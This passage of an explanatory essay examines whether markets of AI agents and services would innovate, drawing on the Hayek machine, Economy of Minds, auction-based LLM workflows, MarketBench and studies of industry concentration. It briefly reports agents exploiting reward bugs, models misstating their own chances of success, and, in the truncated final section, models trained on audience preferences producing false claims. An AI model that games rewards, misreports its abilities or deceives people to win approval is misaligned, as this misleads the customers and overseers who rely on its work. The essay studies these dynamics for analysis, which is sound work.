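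Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic, at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, did build a much smaller economy of programs, which they named Hayek. Its agents are short computer programs, each with some money. They face a puzzle that pays a reward only when they solve it, and they hold an auction before every move. Each agent works out the position its move would produce and bids its estimate of that position's value, up to the money it has. The highest bidder buys the whole puzzle from its current owner, makes its move, and owns the puzzle until the next auction.

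Suppose three agents solve a puzzle with bids of 2, 5 and 8, and the reward is 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, to the world | 5, from the second agent | 3 |
| Second | 5, to the first agent | 8, from the third agent | 3 |
| Third | 8, to the second agent | 10, the reward | 2 |

The gains add up to 8, which is the reward minus the 2 that the first agent paid to start. Only the third agent receives the reward, but all three profit from it.

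If a fourth agent can make the last move just as well and bids 9, it replaces the third agent and gains 1, while the second agent's gain rises from 3 to 4. Competition for the last step pushes more of the reward back to the earlier steps. An agent that does damage will lose money, because it would have to bid more than 8 to move after the second agent, and the next agent may offer only 6 if that move spoils the position.

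This depends on three rules, which Baum and Durdanovic trace partly to Miller and Drexler. Everything of value has an owner, because each auction sells the whole puzzle. Trades are voluntary, because an owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing since it pays itself. Money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. If agents also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole group earns from the world. The first agents are random code and accept many bad trades, but those that do go broke.

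An agent that becomes rich enough creates a slightly altered copy of itself, gives it some starting capital and takes a share of its profits, as an investor would. Agents also pay a small tax on the computing they use. The program deletes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

The main test was a puzzle with coloured blocks. One stack is a template, and the agents have to build a copy of it by moving blocks among three other stacks, one block at a time and always from the top. They earn a reward only if the copy is correct when an agent declares it finished. With 200 blocks in three colours there are 3^200 possible templates, a number with 96 digits, so the agents can't memorise the answers.

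Baum and Durdanovic started with templates of one block and made them taller as the agents improved. After about a week on a late-1990s computer, the best population solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in turn, in a different order for each puzzle, and the reward came only at the end. The other learning methods Baum and Durdanovic tried never got past eight blocks.

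The population had divided the work among three kinds of agent, though nobody had designed these jobs. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy. About a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and the stacker that would make the most progress won the auction. "Closers" declared the copy finished.

In the 200-block runs, the agents' programming language included an instruction that counted how many blocks in the copy were already right. Without it, the population reached about 50 blocks. The best rival method, a neural network, reached eight blocks with the counter and four without, on an easier version in which it didn't have to declare the puzzle finished. The economy did far better with or without the counter, but Baum and Durdanovic ran the rival methods themselves and may have known less about how to get good results from them.

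On Rubik's cube, the agents learned to solve about half of a scrambled cube and then stopped improving. As more of the cube is solved, it takes a longer sequence of turns to fix another piece without disturbing those already in place. Eventually the agents needed a piece of code so long that random changes were very unlikely to produce it, and a partly correct version earned nothing extra. The lamp that works only when all 20 of its details are right presents the same difficulty.

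Baum and Durdanovic also tested their agents on Rush Hour, a commercial puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. Across all runs, the agents solved 15 of the 40 puzzles, but never more than nine in one run.

Some versions of the machine had agents whose only job was to create other agents, which is close to Drexler's idea of services that develop services. The creators earned a share of their creations' profits. After a week, a population with such creators did 30% to 50% better than one in which the program threw away their creations and used random changes instead. So the creators had learned something useful about making agents. But they used so much computing time that this version did no better overall than the simpler machine without them.

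### Breaking the rules

The most informative experiments are those in which Baum and Durdanovic broke their own rules. When the program let agents get money from nowhere, the population quickly came to exploit that source and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Bugs in the code caused this more than once. Setting the tax on computing too high was just as harmful, because money drained out of the economy and the agents became little better than random.

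In another test, the program chose the auction's winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, instead of always selling to the highest bidder. Other researchers had recommended this method. Under it, the agents never solved a puzzle with more than six blocks, even with the counter, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

Choosing an auction's winner at random, with odds proportional to the bids, breaks the rule that trades are voluntary. Suppose one agent bids 8 for the puzzle and another, which would make a useless move, bids 2. The useless agent wins a fifth of the time, and when it does, the previous owner has to accept 2 for something worth 8. In a chain of 100 such auctions, the better bidder would win them all only about once in five billion attempts.

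These results illustrate, in a small, controlled setting, Baumol's claim that the rules determine whether enterprise is useful. The same kinds of agent solved puzzles under one set of rules and lived off free money under another. The researchers could also fix a bad rule and run everything again, and their agents, unlike Penrose's firms, could not stop them.

### A hard machine to rebuild

In 2001, Kwee and colleagues reported an attempt to rebuild a later version of the machine, whose agents used a more powerful programming language. Baum and Durdanovic had found that five rules in this language could together solve the block puzzle at any height. When Kwee and colleagues put these rules into their own machine, the population reliably built stacks of 20 and then 30 blocks.

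But their machine could not find the five rules by itself. It usually stalled at a height of about five blocks. With the five rules in place, progress still slowed when the researchers let agents have children, even with mutation switched off. They suspected that the newcomers disrupted the team by automatically bidding slightly more than the existing agents and winning. They concluded that keeping the machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

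Unlike the original, the version by Kwee and colleagues gave each agent a single rule, paid a fixed reward whatever the size of the puzzle, and used a different method for adjusting bids. Their failure therefore doesn't refute the earlier result, which also came from a different version of the machine. But the failure does suggest that the three rules about property and money are not enough, and that much depends on settings the theory barely covers.

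They had more success with a small maze. An agent starts on the left or the right and has to reach food in the middle. On the way it passes a spot that looks the same on both sides, but the correct move is east on one side and west on the other. The agents can tell the two spots apart only by using a single bit of memory. After about 1,000 attempts, some agents had specialised in setting the bit early on, and others used it later to choose the direction. Setting the bit doesn't bring any agent closer to the food, but the next agent paid for it, and in this case that payment solved the credit assignment problem.

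### Economy of Minds

Random changes to code rarely produce anything useful, which is partly why the Hayek machine got stuck. A language model can instead read a failed attempt and suggest an improvement. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to update Baum's idea.

All the agents in one of their populations run on the same language model, and they differ only in their *prompts*, the written instructions that tell the model what to do. An agent's prompt says when it should offer to act and how. The economy then works like this:

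1. The agents whose conditions fit the current state of the task enter an auction, and the one with the highest bid acts.
2. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the house.
3. The last agent to act receives a reward that depends on the result.
4. Every agent pays rent from time to time, and the program removes any that go bankrupt.
5. The language model writes new agents, either by varying the prompt of a rich agent (which Qi and colleagues call exploitation) or by correcting the prompt of a failed one (exploration).

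The system sets a new agent's bid slightly above its highest competitor's the first time the agent could act, so the agent wins once, and the bid then stays fixed. An agent whose bid is too high for what it contributes goes bankrupt, while one whose bid is low gets rich, and its offspring replace it by bidding slightly more. Qi and colleagues prove that winning bids end up close to what the best agent is worth, provided that good new agents keep arriving whenever bids are too low. The proof therefore assumes the entry of new agents, which Penrose thought a theory of competition had to explain.

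They tested the economy on competition mathematics (the MATH collection), questions about company accounts, open-ended science questions, the arrangement of calculations on an AI chip, and a program that sends data cheaply between data centres. They deliberately limited what each agent could do. In mathematics, for example, an agent could write only a few lines at a time, and in finance it could use only one of four tools. The competing systems in the table below had no such limits, and most were single agents with access to everything.

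| Task | Economy, average | Economy, best run | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with a small Llama model | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% (single agent) |
| Company accounts | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% (single agent) |
| Science questions | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best (self-improving agents) |
| Chip design, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | – | 43.1 (single agent) |
| Data transfer, cost in dollars (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 (program that evolves code) |

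In mathematics, the economy averaged 43.9%, 8 points below the single agent's 51.9%. In their main comparison, Qi and colleagues use the economy's best run, which scored 57.0%. The economy did greatly improve the limited agents, which started at 15.9%, but on average it didn't make up for the limits the researchers had imposed on them.

A system's best run can overstate its ability, particularly on a short test. The finance and science tests had 20 questions each, so one more correct answer adds 5 percentage points. If a system with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly takes such a test ten times, its average score will be about 50%, but its best score will typically be about 67%. The science averages may understate the trained agents' ability, because they include checkpoints from throughout training, when the agents were still learning.

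The data-transfer result looks stronger. The economy's average over three attempts beat the rival by more than a quarter, using 30 rounds of improvement to the rival's 300. On the chip task, the economy's score was half that of a specialised design program (lower is better), but a single agent with the same language model achieved most of that gain.

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to see which ones mattered on the finance test.

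| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without correcting failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the average score by less than one question out of 20, while removing the correction of failed agents lowered it by more than five. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rewriting the agents rather than auctioning the right to act. Dosi and colleagues found something similar among real manufacturers, whose productivity grew mainly through improvement inside firms. The payments were still useful because they determined which agents the language model copied or corrected.

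In the science task, this rewriting made the prompts of one line of agents more specific. The first prompt gave general advice to work carefully and show the algebra. Five generations later, the prompt also told the agent to count the equations and unknowns before starting, look for symmetries, and put the answer back into the original equations. Separate checking agents did some of this work at first, and one early success took ten steps. A later success took three, although the checkers were still available. The prompt developed mostly on physics and chemistry questions but later helped with biology.

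The researchers also tested whether one agent with access to all the tools would take over. When they added such an agent to the finance task, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while the specialists kept growing. Its prompt had filled up with general warnings, whereas the specialists' prompts had become more exact. This was only one test, and Qi and colleagues accept that bankruptcy wouldn't always prevent a monopoly. Agents that collude can pass money among themselves, so as a group they go broke only if they lose money in their dealings with everyone else.

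### When there is only one buyer

Payment can pass credit backwards only if the next agent pays a fair price. Suppose the third agent in the chain with bids of 2, 5 and 8 has no competitor. It has no reason to bid 8 when it could win with 0.01. The second agent, which paid 5, then loses nearly all of it and stops buying, so the first agent loses its customer.

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, produced this collapse in a simulated translation network. Each agent translated between one pair of languages at some cost, and a finished translation earned $1. Going from French to English through Spanish cost 2 cents, while the direct route cost 50. With one agent for each pair of languages, bids fell towards zero, the early translators couldn't cover their costs, and the market failed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs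 restored the market, and translations then took the cheaper route. Two agents per pair were enough for some bidding methods, while others needed four.

Too much competition is also a problem. In 2020, Chang and colleagues proved that agents who each pursue their own profit can together find the best overall plan, assuming every agent has an exact copy to compete with. But if two identical agents both value a job at 10, the winner has to pay 10 and gains nothing. Gemp and colleagues point out that nobody would then have a reason to take part, or to let others copy their agent. In the maze of Kwee and colleagues, every bid rose to 100, the full value of the reward, and the agents kept taking part only because they were programmed to.

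Gemp and colleagues criticise Economy of Minds because its agents don't try to earn more. The agents in their own system are more like real firms, with profit as a goal. Each agent uses a small neural network to estimate what a task is worth and decide how far below that to bid. In the simplest method, the agent bids a little less after winning and a little more after losing.

One of their tests was a market for news. Eight agents searched four separate collections of documents, two agents to each collection, and another agent bought what they found and wrote the answer. The market succeeded on 73.4% of tasks. A single agent with the same small model succeeded on 48.4%, and one with a much larger model succeeded on 78.8% but cost about ten times as much as the market. With another bidding method, the market succeeded on only 40.0%, worse than the single small agent.

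In a mathematics test, agents bid to write a solution, check it or improve it, while one agent bid only to submit the current answer. Work therefore continued only when some agent valued it above stopping. The market got 74.8% of problems right, against 72.6% for a central coordinator that did slightly less reworking. The difference was small but statistically significant.

On a third test, where the answer was in two of ten paragraphs, the market and a single agent with the same model were both about 85% accurate, but the market cost about eight times as much.

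Most of that extra cost came from an *assessor*, a language model that looked at the whole task before each auction and scored how useful each agent would be. The news market and the mathematics test also relied on an assessor. Gemp and colleagues list this reliance among their system's limitations. It also matters for any comparison with Hayek's markets, where nobody has an overview, because here a central program had one and the agents used its scores to decide what to bid.

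### Who set the tasks

Payment between neighbouring agents can solve credit assignment in some settings. In the Hayek machine, it coordinated chains of hundreds of agents, although no supervisor judged the separate steps and no agent understood the whole solution. This supports premise 3, but the process worked only under carefully chosen rules and with enough competition at each step.

The Hayek machine also supports premise 2 in a way that history can't, because the machine's agents had no ambition. New agents kept appearing because Baum and Durdanovic had written a rule that rich agents reproduce, so the supply of new trials didn't depend on any agent wanting ever more profit. But a new agent took almost no resources to create, and it competed for the same reward as all the others. No agent had to decide whether a different project was worth the resources.

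The evidence for open-endedness is much weaker, because people set every task and every reward. They often supplied the important ideas too. Baum and Durdanovic wrote the counter for the block puzzle. When they realised that their agents' language could not express the idea of one small piece of a Rubik's cube, they added that idea themselves. Qi and colleagues decided beforehand that there should be planners and checkers.

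The economies also did not keep surprising anyone who understood them. An observer who knows how the cleaners, stackers and closers work learns nothing new from a taller stack. On the chip task, Qi and colleagues' population of agents repeatedly found a clever way of arranging the calculations without being given it as a template, but chip engineers already knew that arrangement.

All of these systems are economies in Hayek's strict sense, since one scoring rule ranks every outcome. Miller and Drexler had instead proposed a market open to many human customers who want different things and pay with their own money. New tasks would then come from the customers, and the programs would have to find out what customers would pay for.

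## Whether a market of AI services would innovate

The fourth premise of the argument from markets is that AI services could replace the people and firms who innovate today. To do so, they would have to try different things, judge what each job will cost, start new ventures and compete with each other. There would also have to be a reason to leave this work to a market, because a single office that knew as much as the services did could tell them what to do.

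### Services that build services

Drexler's case begins with AI research. Advances in AI let machines take over human tasks one at a time. AI research consists of human tasks, such as choosing a neural network's design or testing a new version, so machines will gradually take over those too, and each advance will speed up the next. The improvement happens across a collection of tools, each of which can stay as it is until a better one replaces it, so, as Drexler points out, no program needs to rewrite itself.

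He distinguishes building a service from using it. A translation service may draw on a lot of history or chemistry, but it doesn't need the ability to develop AI systems. Other services build and upgrade it. They interpret what a customer wants, suggest designs, ask for clarification, test the result and collect feedback.

Drexler explains how many narrow services could handle almost any request by picturing tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space. Software can describe requests and services as lists of numbers and send each request to the nearest service. Suppose a customer wants a Portuguese lease summarised in Welsh. If there are services that translate Portuguese, summarise contracts and write Welsh, a coordinating service can chain them together. If none of them can handle Welsh legal terms, the request falls into a gap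 between regions and goes to a service that builds new services. Building a new service takes longer and requires a fuller description of the task.

Drexler considers a set of services that can fill any such gap to be general intelligence, even though no single service has it. He compares it to a large company, where one person knows organic chemistry, another knows finance, and nobody needs to know both. In his account, people choose the aims. He doubts that competition will force them to hand over strategic decisions, because speed matters less in these decisions than in trading or combat, the stakes are higher, and people can take advice from an AI system and still decide for themselves.

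Filling a gap is a kind of innovation, but it begins with a request, so Drexler's services resemble the imagined lamp workshops that work only on commission. He also expected that people would for some time keep defining the "search spaces", the ranges of designs that automated searches look through. A program might test thousands of shapes for a battery's electrode, but someone first has to decide that the shape is worth varying.

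This proposal does not depend on a market, since one company could own every service and assign the work itself. Drexler values competition mainly as a safeguard, because independent systems can propose rival designs and look for faults in each other's work. That works only if the systems really differ. In 2019 he thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. Today, however, a single large language model can translate, summarise contracts and write code, and companies make many services out of it by adding different instructions, tools and training. This makes new services cheap to build, but a thousand of them may run on the same few models.

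### Whether the services would try different things

If a thousand services all have the same idea, the market gets one trial for the price of a thousand.

Researchers have mostly measured similarity between models by comparing their mistakes. Two models that both give the right answer may have nothing else in common, but a shared wrong answer suggests that they reason alike or learned from similar material. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

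*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on large sets of test questions and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. More accurate models agreed more. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

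*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models therefore scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the right answer was usually available even when the vote missed it. A market could do better than a vote if customers can test the answers they buy, or if the model with the right answer can detect that it is right.

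Forecasts show the cost of similarity more exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall together. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts shrinks the typical error to this fraction of one forecaster's:

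square root of (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

| Correlation between errors | Reduction with three forecasters | Reduction with any number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (people) | 32% | at most 55% |
| 0.77 (the three models) | 8% | at most 12% |

Adding a million more forecasters like these models would help less than adding two people to a panel of one.

Part of the similarity may come from the questions. A tempting wrong option, or a mistake in the answer key, would produce shared errors even among unrelated models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how often a given pair would agree anyway. Its measure also counts the cases where only one of the two was wrong, so a pair that seldom fails together doesn't look similar just because its few joint failures match.

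A greater weakness is that all these tests have set answers, and a proposal for a new product does not. Two models with the same misconception about Colombian law might still design different lamps. Services built on the same model can also differ in their instructions, private data and customers. In Economy of Minds, agents that shared one model became distinct specialists.

Different models also have somewhat different abilities. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) compared six language models on the same 50 programming tasks. The best model solved 37. The other five together solved 5 of the 13 tasks that the best one failed, so someone using all six could have solved 42, but only by knowing which model to pick for each task.

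### Whether a service can price its own work

In a market, the services themselves would supply that knowledge through their bids. Suppose a customer values a repair at $10. A cheap agent costs $1 to run and can do half of all repairs, while an expensive one costs $3 and can do 80%. She gains $5 on average if she always uses the expensive agent and $4 if she always uses the cheap one. Now suppose each agent can identify beforehand which repairs it can do, and bids only on those. The cheap agent takes its half, the expensive one takes what it can of the rest, and no money is spent on attempts that would fail. The average gain rises to $7.30 if the two agents' abilities are unrelated. It rises only to $6.60 if the expensive agent can do every repair the cheap one can, so here too the gain is smaller when the agents are more similar.

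Fradkin and Krishnan based their benchmark on a model of this kind. They used 93 real faults in open-source software, each with tests that show whether a repair works. Before a model attempted a repair, it had to state its chance of succeeding at the first attempt and the number of tokens it would use. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost.)

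The researchers then turned each forecast into a bid, the lowest payment at which the job would be worth taking. A model received nothing for a failed repair and faced a penalty of $2, so the bid was:

(token cost + 2 × chance of failure) / chance of success

For a repair that costs 10 cents, a stated chance of 80% gives a bid of about $0.63, while 93% gives $0.26 and 63% gives $1.33. The simulated customer would pay at most a random amount between zero and $1, so a model that always stated 93% would get about three-quarters of the jobs, and one that always stated 63% would get none.

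| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won | Profit per task (with perfect knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 ($0.260) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 ($0.288) |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 ($0.391) |
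| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 ($0.375) |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 ($0.385) |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 ($0.227) |

The models were about equally good at the repairs, but the chances of success they stated varied widely. Only the two Claude models forecast their results better than quoting the average success rate for every task would have. All six used more tokens than they forecast, and Gemini used 31 times as many.

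In this simulation, GPT-5.2 underestimated its ability and bid too high to win nearly any of the jobs, although it would have done four-fifths of them correctly. Gemini was overconfident and earned the most. But each model bid alone against a random price, so Gemini could not take work from a model better suited to it.

In a second experiment, all six models bid on each of the 50 tasks, and a scoring rule chose the winner from their prices and stated chances of success. If the winner failed, a different model got a second attempt. This market solved 29 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2 working alone with the same tools. In a repeat run, it solved only 23, mainly because Gemini won the bidding on many tasks and then failed them. When a central program read the tasks and assigned the work instead, the models solved 27. The market solved 28 when the researchers first told each model how often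 it had succeeded in the past and how overconfident it had been.

Fradkin and Krishnan warn against reading much into these numbers, since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks. The experiment doesn't show that the market was better or worse than the central program. Tools seem to have mattered more than either the market or the central program, since GPT-5.2 working alone solved 37 of the tasks when it could run tests and revise its work.

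Newer models may judge themselves better. But invention is harder to judge than repair, because a model can learn its record on past repairs, while nobody has a record of making something for the first time. People misjudge new ventures too, and markets have innovated anyway. In Alchian's account, markets can do this without accurate forecasts as long as there are many varied attempts and those that lose money end, though someone has to pay for the attempts that fail.

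### Who would start a service

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) what happens when AI agents trade with each other on a large scale. They ask whether anyone designs such an economy on purpose and how far events inside it can affect the ordinary economy. They think the present course leads to an unplanned agent economy with few barriers between it and the ordinary one, so AI agents would in effect be taking part in the economy we already have.

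The agents in their examples have budgets. Suppose your assistant program and a stranger's both try to book the same hotel room. Yours gives way because you care more about another request, and the stranger's assistant pays it in a currency made for agents, which yours can spend on that other request. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agents the same amount to start with, so that people with more money don't automatically get the computing power or data that everyone wants. They accept that a more capable agent may still get more for the same budget.

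Such an agent decides how to spend money on what its user already wants. This differs from spending money to start a service that customers haven't asked for.

Tomašev and colleagues think creative destruction works partly because markets give credit to the people and firms that improve things. They want agent markets to do the same by passing credit back from the agent that serves the user to the agents that helped it, much as the Hayek machine did with its bids. Agents would then have a reason to specialise in what they do best. But they would get this credit after their work has proved useful, and a new service costs money before it has helped anyone.

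An AI service could do much of a founder's work. For example, a company could give a program $10,000 a month to launch 20 small services at $500 each and, after a month, close those that nobody uses. If one launch in 20 succeeds on average and is worth $15,000, the company would gain $5,000 a month. The program needs no ambition, and its task ends when it has spent the month's budget, which fits Drexler's description of an AI service.

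The company's owners still bear the risk. All 20 launches will fail in about 36% of months, and after a few such months the owners have to decide whether to go on. They could remove themselves from that decision by writing a rule that the program keeps whatever its services earn and spends it on further launches. The launches would then continue as long as they paid for themselves, much as rich agents in the Hayek machine kept producing new agents. New services could keep entering the market even though none had endless growth as its goal. But somebody has to write the rule and put up the first $10,000, and a run of bad luck could end the enterprise.

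### Depending on a competitor

Developers of new services also need a reason to expect that a better product will win customers. A few firms can dominate an industry even while its products improve rapidly, so the frequent release of new AI models doesn't prove that competition is strong. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, give the examples of personal computers and disk drives, which improved very fast while a small number of firms often held most of the market.

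They separate two ways a firm can keep rivals out. It can protect what it knows, through patents or secrecy, or it can control the other things a rival would need. They expect knowledge about AI to spread, so patents and secrecy won't keep newcomers out for long. It is harder for newcomers to get computing power, private data, and the information that a developer collects from a popular model's users and uses to improve the model. Around 2024, they predicted that a few companies would control the underlying models and that newcomers would build applications on top of them.

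This pattern is older than chatbots. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, which describes the industry around 2020, found the same few large companies supplying the computing power, writing the tools and using the results in their own products. It also notes that AI, unlike a steam engine, improves through use, which favours companies that already have many users.

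Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominated the supply of AI models by May 2026, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). Nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake of the start-up programme Y Combinator built their business around AI, and nearly all of them depended on those three suppliers. The suppliers also sell their own applications, so many new companies buy their most important input from a competitor.

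A supplier can use this position. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off access to its Claude models for Windsurf, which made a programming tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler see a similar risk in Cursor, another maker of programming tools, which let users choose among many companies' models. By May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor. Under one owner, Cursor and xAI would have a reason to favour each other.

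The formula for the value of a patent shows how the risk of being cut off by a supplier could discourage new services. Suppose a service would earn $1 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and there is a 15% chance each year that a better service replaces it. The service is worth $1 million / (0.05 + 0.15), or $5 million. If there is also a 20% chance each year that its supplier cuts it off, the denominator rises to 0.40 and the value falls to $2.5 million. A founder who needs $3 million to build the service would go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

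Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to forbid suppliers to cut off or slow down customers for competing with them, as older laws did for railways and telephone companies. Their examples don't show how often suppliers do this. Such a law could also lead developers to invest less, because they may pay for their next model partly with earnings from their own applications and would have to help every competitor on equal terms. Schumpeter's argument for some protection applies to these developers as well as to newcomers.

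Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a large company might also release its models openly to weaken its rivals, as Meta said it would. A service that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't need anyone's permission to continue. But they doubt that the company would keep releasing models openly once doing so stopped serving its interests.

### Whether one office could do it instead

Hayek thought a central office could not replace the market because it could never collect the knowledge that people use in their daily decisions. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this case by turning much local knowledge into records that anyone can copy, and by letting one office take in far more of them.

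Their example is a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps the benefit even if she falls out with the chain. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, the head office gains nothing by owning her ovens and weakens her reason to learn. But if the till and the cameras record what she knows, the head office can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés.

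In their model, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information the head office can handle. λ is how many times as valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office coordinates her café with the others, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could obtain without the chain. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort 4.8 times as valuable if the head office can handle information from 25 cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if AI lets it handle information from all 100.

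Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to schedule when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. These systems centralised the daily adjustments that Hayek thought managers had to make on the spot. They are better evidence about the use of existing knowledge than about innovation, because they didn't centralise the invention of new biscuits.

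Hayek's defenders can reply that new local knowledge keeps arising. With a live feed from every steamer, a central office would know about empty space before the ship sailed, so AI answers that part of his case. But the maker of tin figures learned about zinc only by trying a sample, and no feed could have contained that knowledge beforehand. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly agree. They write that local decisions may have the advantage in times of turbulence and innovation, that machines struggle with rare cases, and that machines themselves create unplanned situations. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

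The reply is weaker for AI services than for people. If one company runs all the services, it can record the result of every trial as soon as it happens and order trials of its own. New knowledge then still comes from trying things, but not from separate owners. Fradkin and Krishnan point out that this changes when different operators run the agents, because each has tools and data that the others can't see.

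Separate owners also help before a trial, when nobody knows whether an idea is good. Suppose an odd idea has a 10% chance of appealing to any one investor. A single office will probably turn it down, and then nobody tries it. With ten investors who judge independently, the chance that at least one of them pays for it is 65%. Giving up lithium metal in batteries was once such an odd idea. But if all ten investors ask the same language model for advice, their judgements are no longer independent, and the chance could fall towards 10%.

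### Who chooses the research

Science is one of the main uses that Tomašev and colleagues imagine for an agent economy. They describe a loop in which agents propose ideas, run experiments and refine the results, and they call the loop open-ended. They think even very capable agents would have to trade, because experiments use up materials and energy, and other organisations own many of the instruments, simulators and data. An agent could pay for these in small amounts and within seconds, whereas a grant application takes months. Smaller laboratories might then attempt work they can't afford today.

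The agents in this example act for organisations, and different research questions benefit different people. A laboratory's agent might buy an hour on another laboratory's simulator, but its own laboratory would already have chosen the question.

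## What a market of AI services would select for

Customers would help decide which AI services earn enough to continue, regardless of who chooses the questions. Premise 3 relies on this selection by profit and loss. Among human firms, this selection favours whatever is profitable, whether or not it is good for customers. Among AI services, it is also less obvious what customers are selecting.

### What customers choose and what developers copy

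Suppose a shop owner pays for a service that summarises contracts. She is choosing a prompt, the model that follows it, a product with its own price and website, and the provider that sells it. If she leaves because the website is slow, the provider may close the product and discard an excellent prompt. The model will hardly be affected, because thousands of other products use it. Bad traits can also spread along with good ones. If the cheapest summariser runs on a model that invents a clause in one contract out of fifty, customers who choose it for its price help spread that model.

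Prompts, models and providers also differ in what they pass on. A developer can copy a prompt exactly in a second, and a rival who can't see the prompt can still imitate the product. A new model often takes over its predecessor's training data and methods. A provider keeps its staff, money and name from one product to the next. In Economy of Minds, selection worked on prompts because all the agents shared one model. In a market where a few companies supply the models, customers would select mainly among products and providers.

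Customers who switch services change how much work each service gets, but not how any service behaves. Developers change behaviour by training, and they can train on records of what customers preferred. Training may well have the larger effect. Among manufacturers, too, improvement within firms mattered more than shifts of business between them, and a developer can retrain a model far faster than customers can abandon it.

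Who controls the copying also matters. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, take up a distinction between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings. They want regulators to have measurable thresholds for telling when an AI system can evolve enough to need controls. A company that retrains its model on customers' ratings is a breeder. A program that uses its services' earnings to launch more services is closer to an ecosystem.

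### Paying for what one can see

A customer can reward only what she can observe. George Akerlof used second-hand cars in "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) to show that when buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive out good ones. Suppose a good contract summary is worth 100 to a customer and costs 80 to produce, while a bad one is worth 40 and costs 20. If half the summaries are bad and nobody can tell which, a customer will pay at most 70, the average value. The good services can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only bad summaries remain.

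Customers can usually judge some aspects of a service's quality, but these may not be the ones that matter most. The shop owner pays for a summary because she doesn't want to read 90 pages. She can see that the summary is clear and arrived quickly, but not that it missed the clause about early termination. If customers like her choose the clearest summaries, summaries will become clearer, but they will become more accurate only if the clearer ones also tend to be more accurate.

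### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models on an audience's choices. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different personalities, who each said what they thought of both messages and chose one.

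El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared new messages with the original facts and flagged false claims. The table shows the second method's results. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

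| Messages | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
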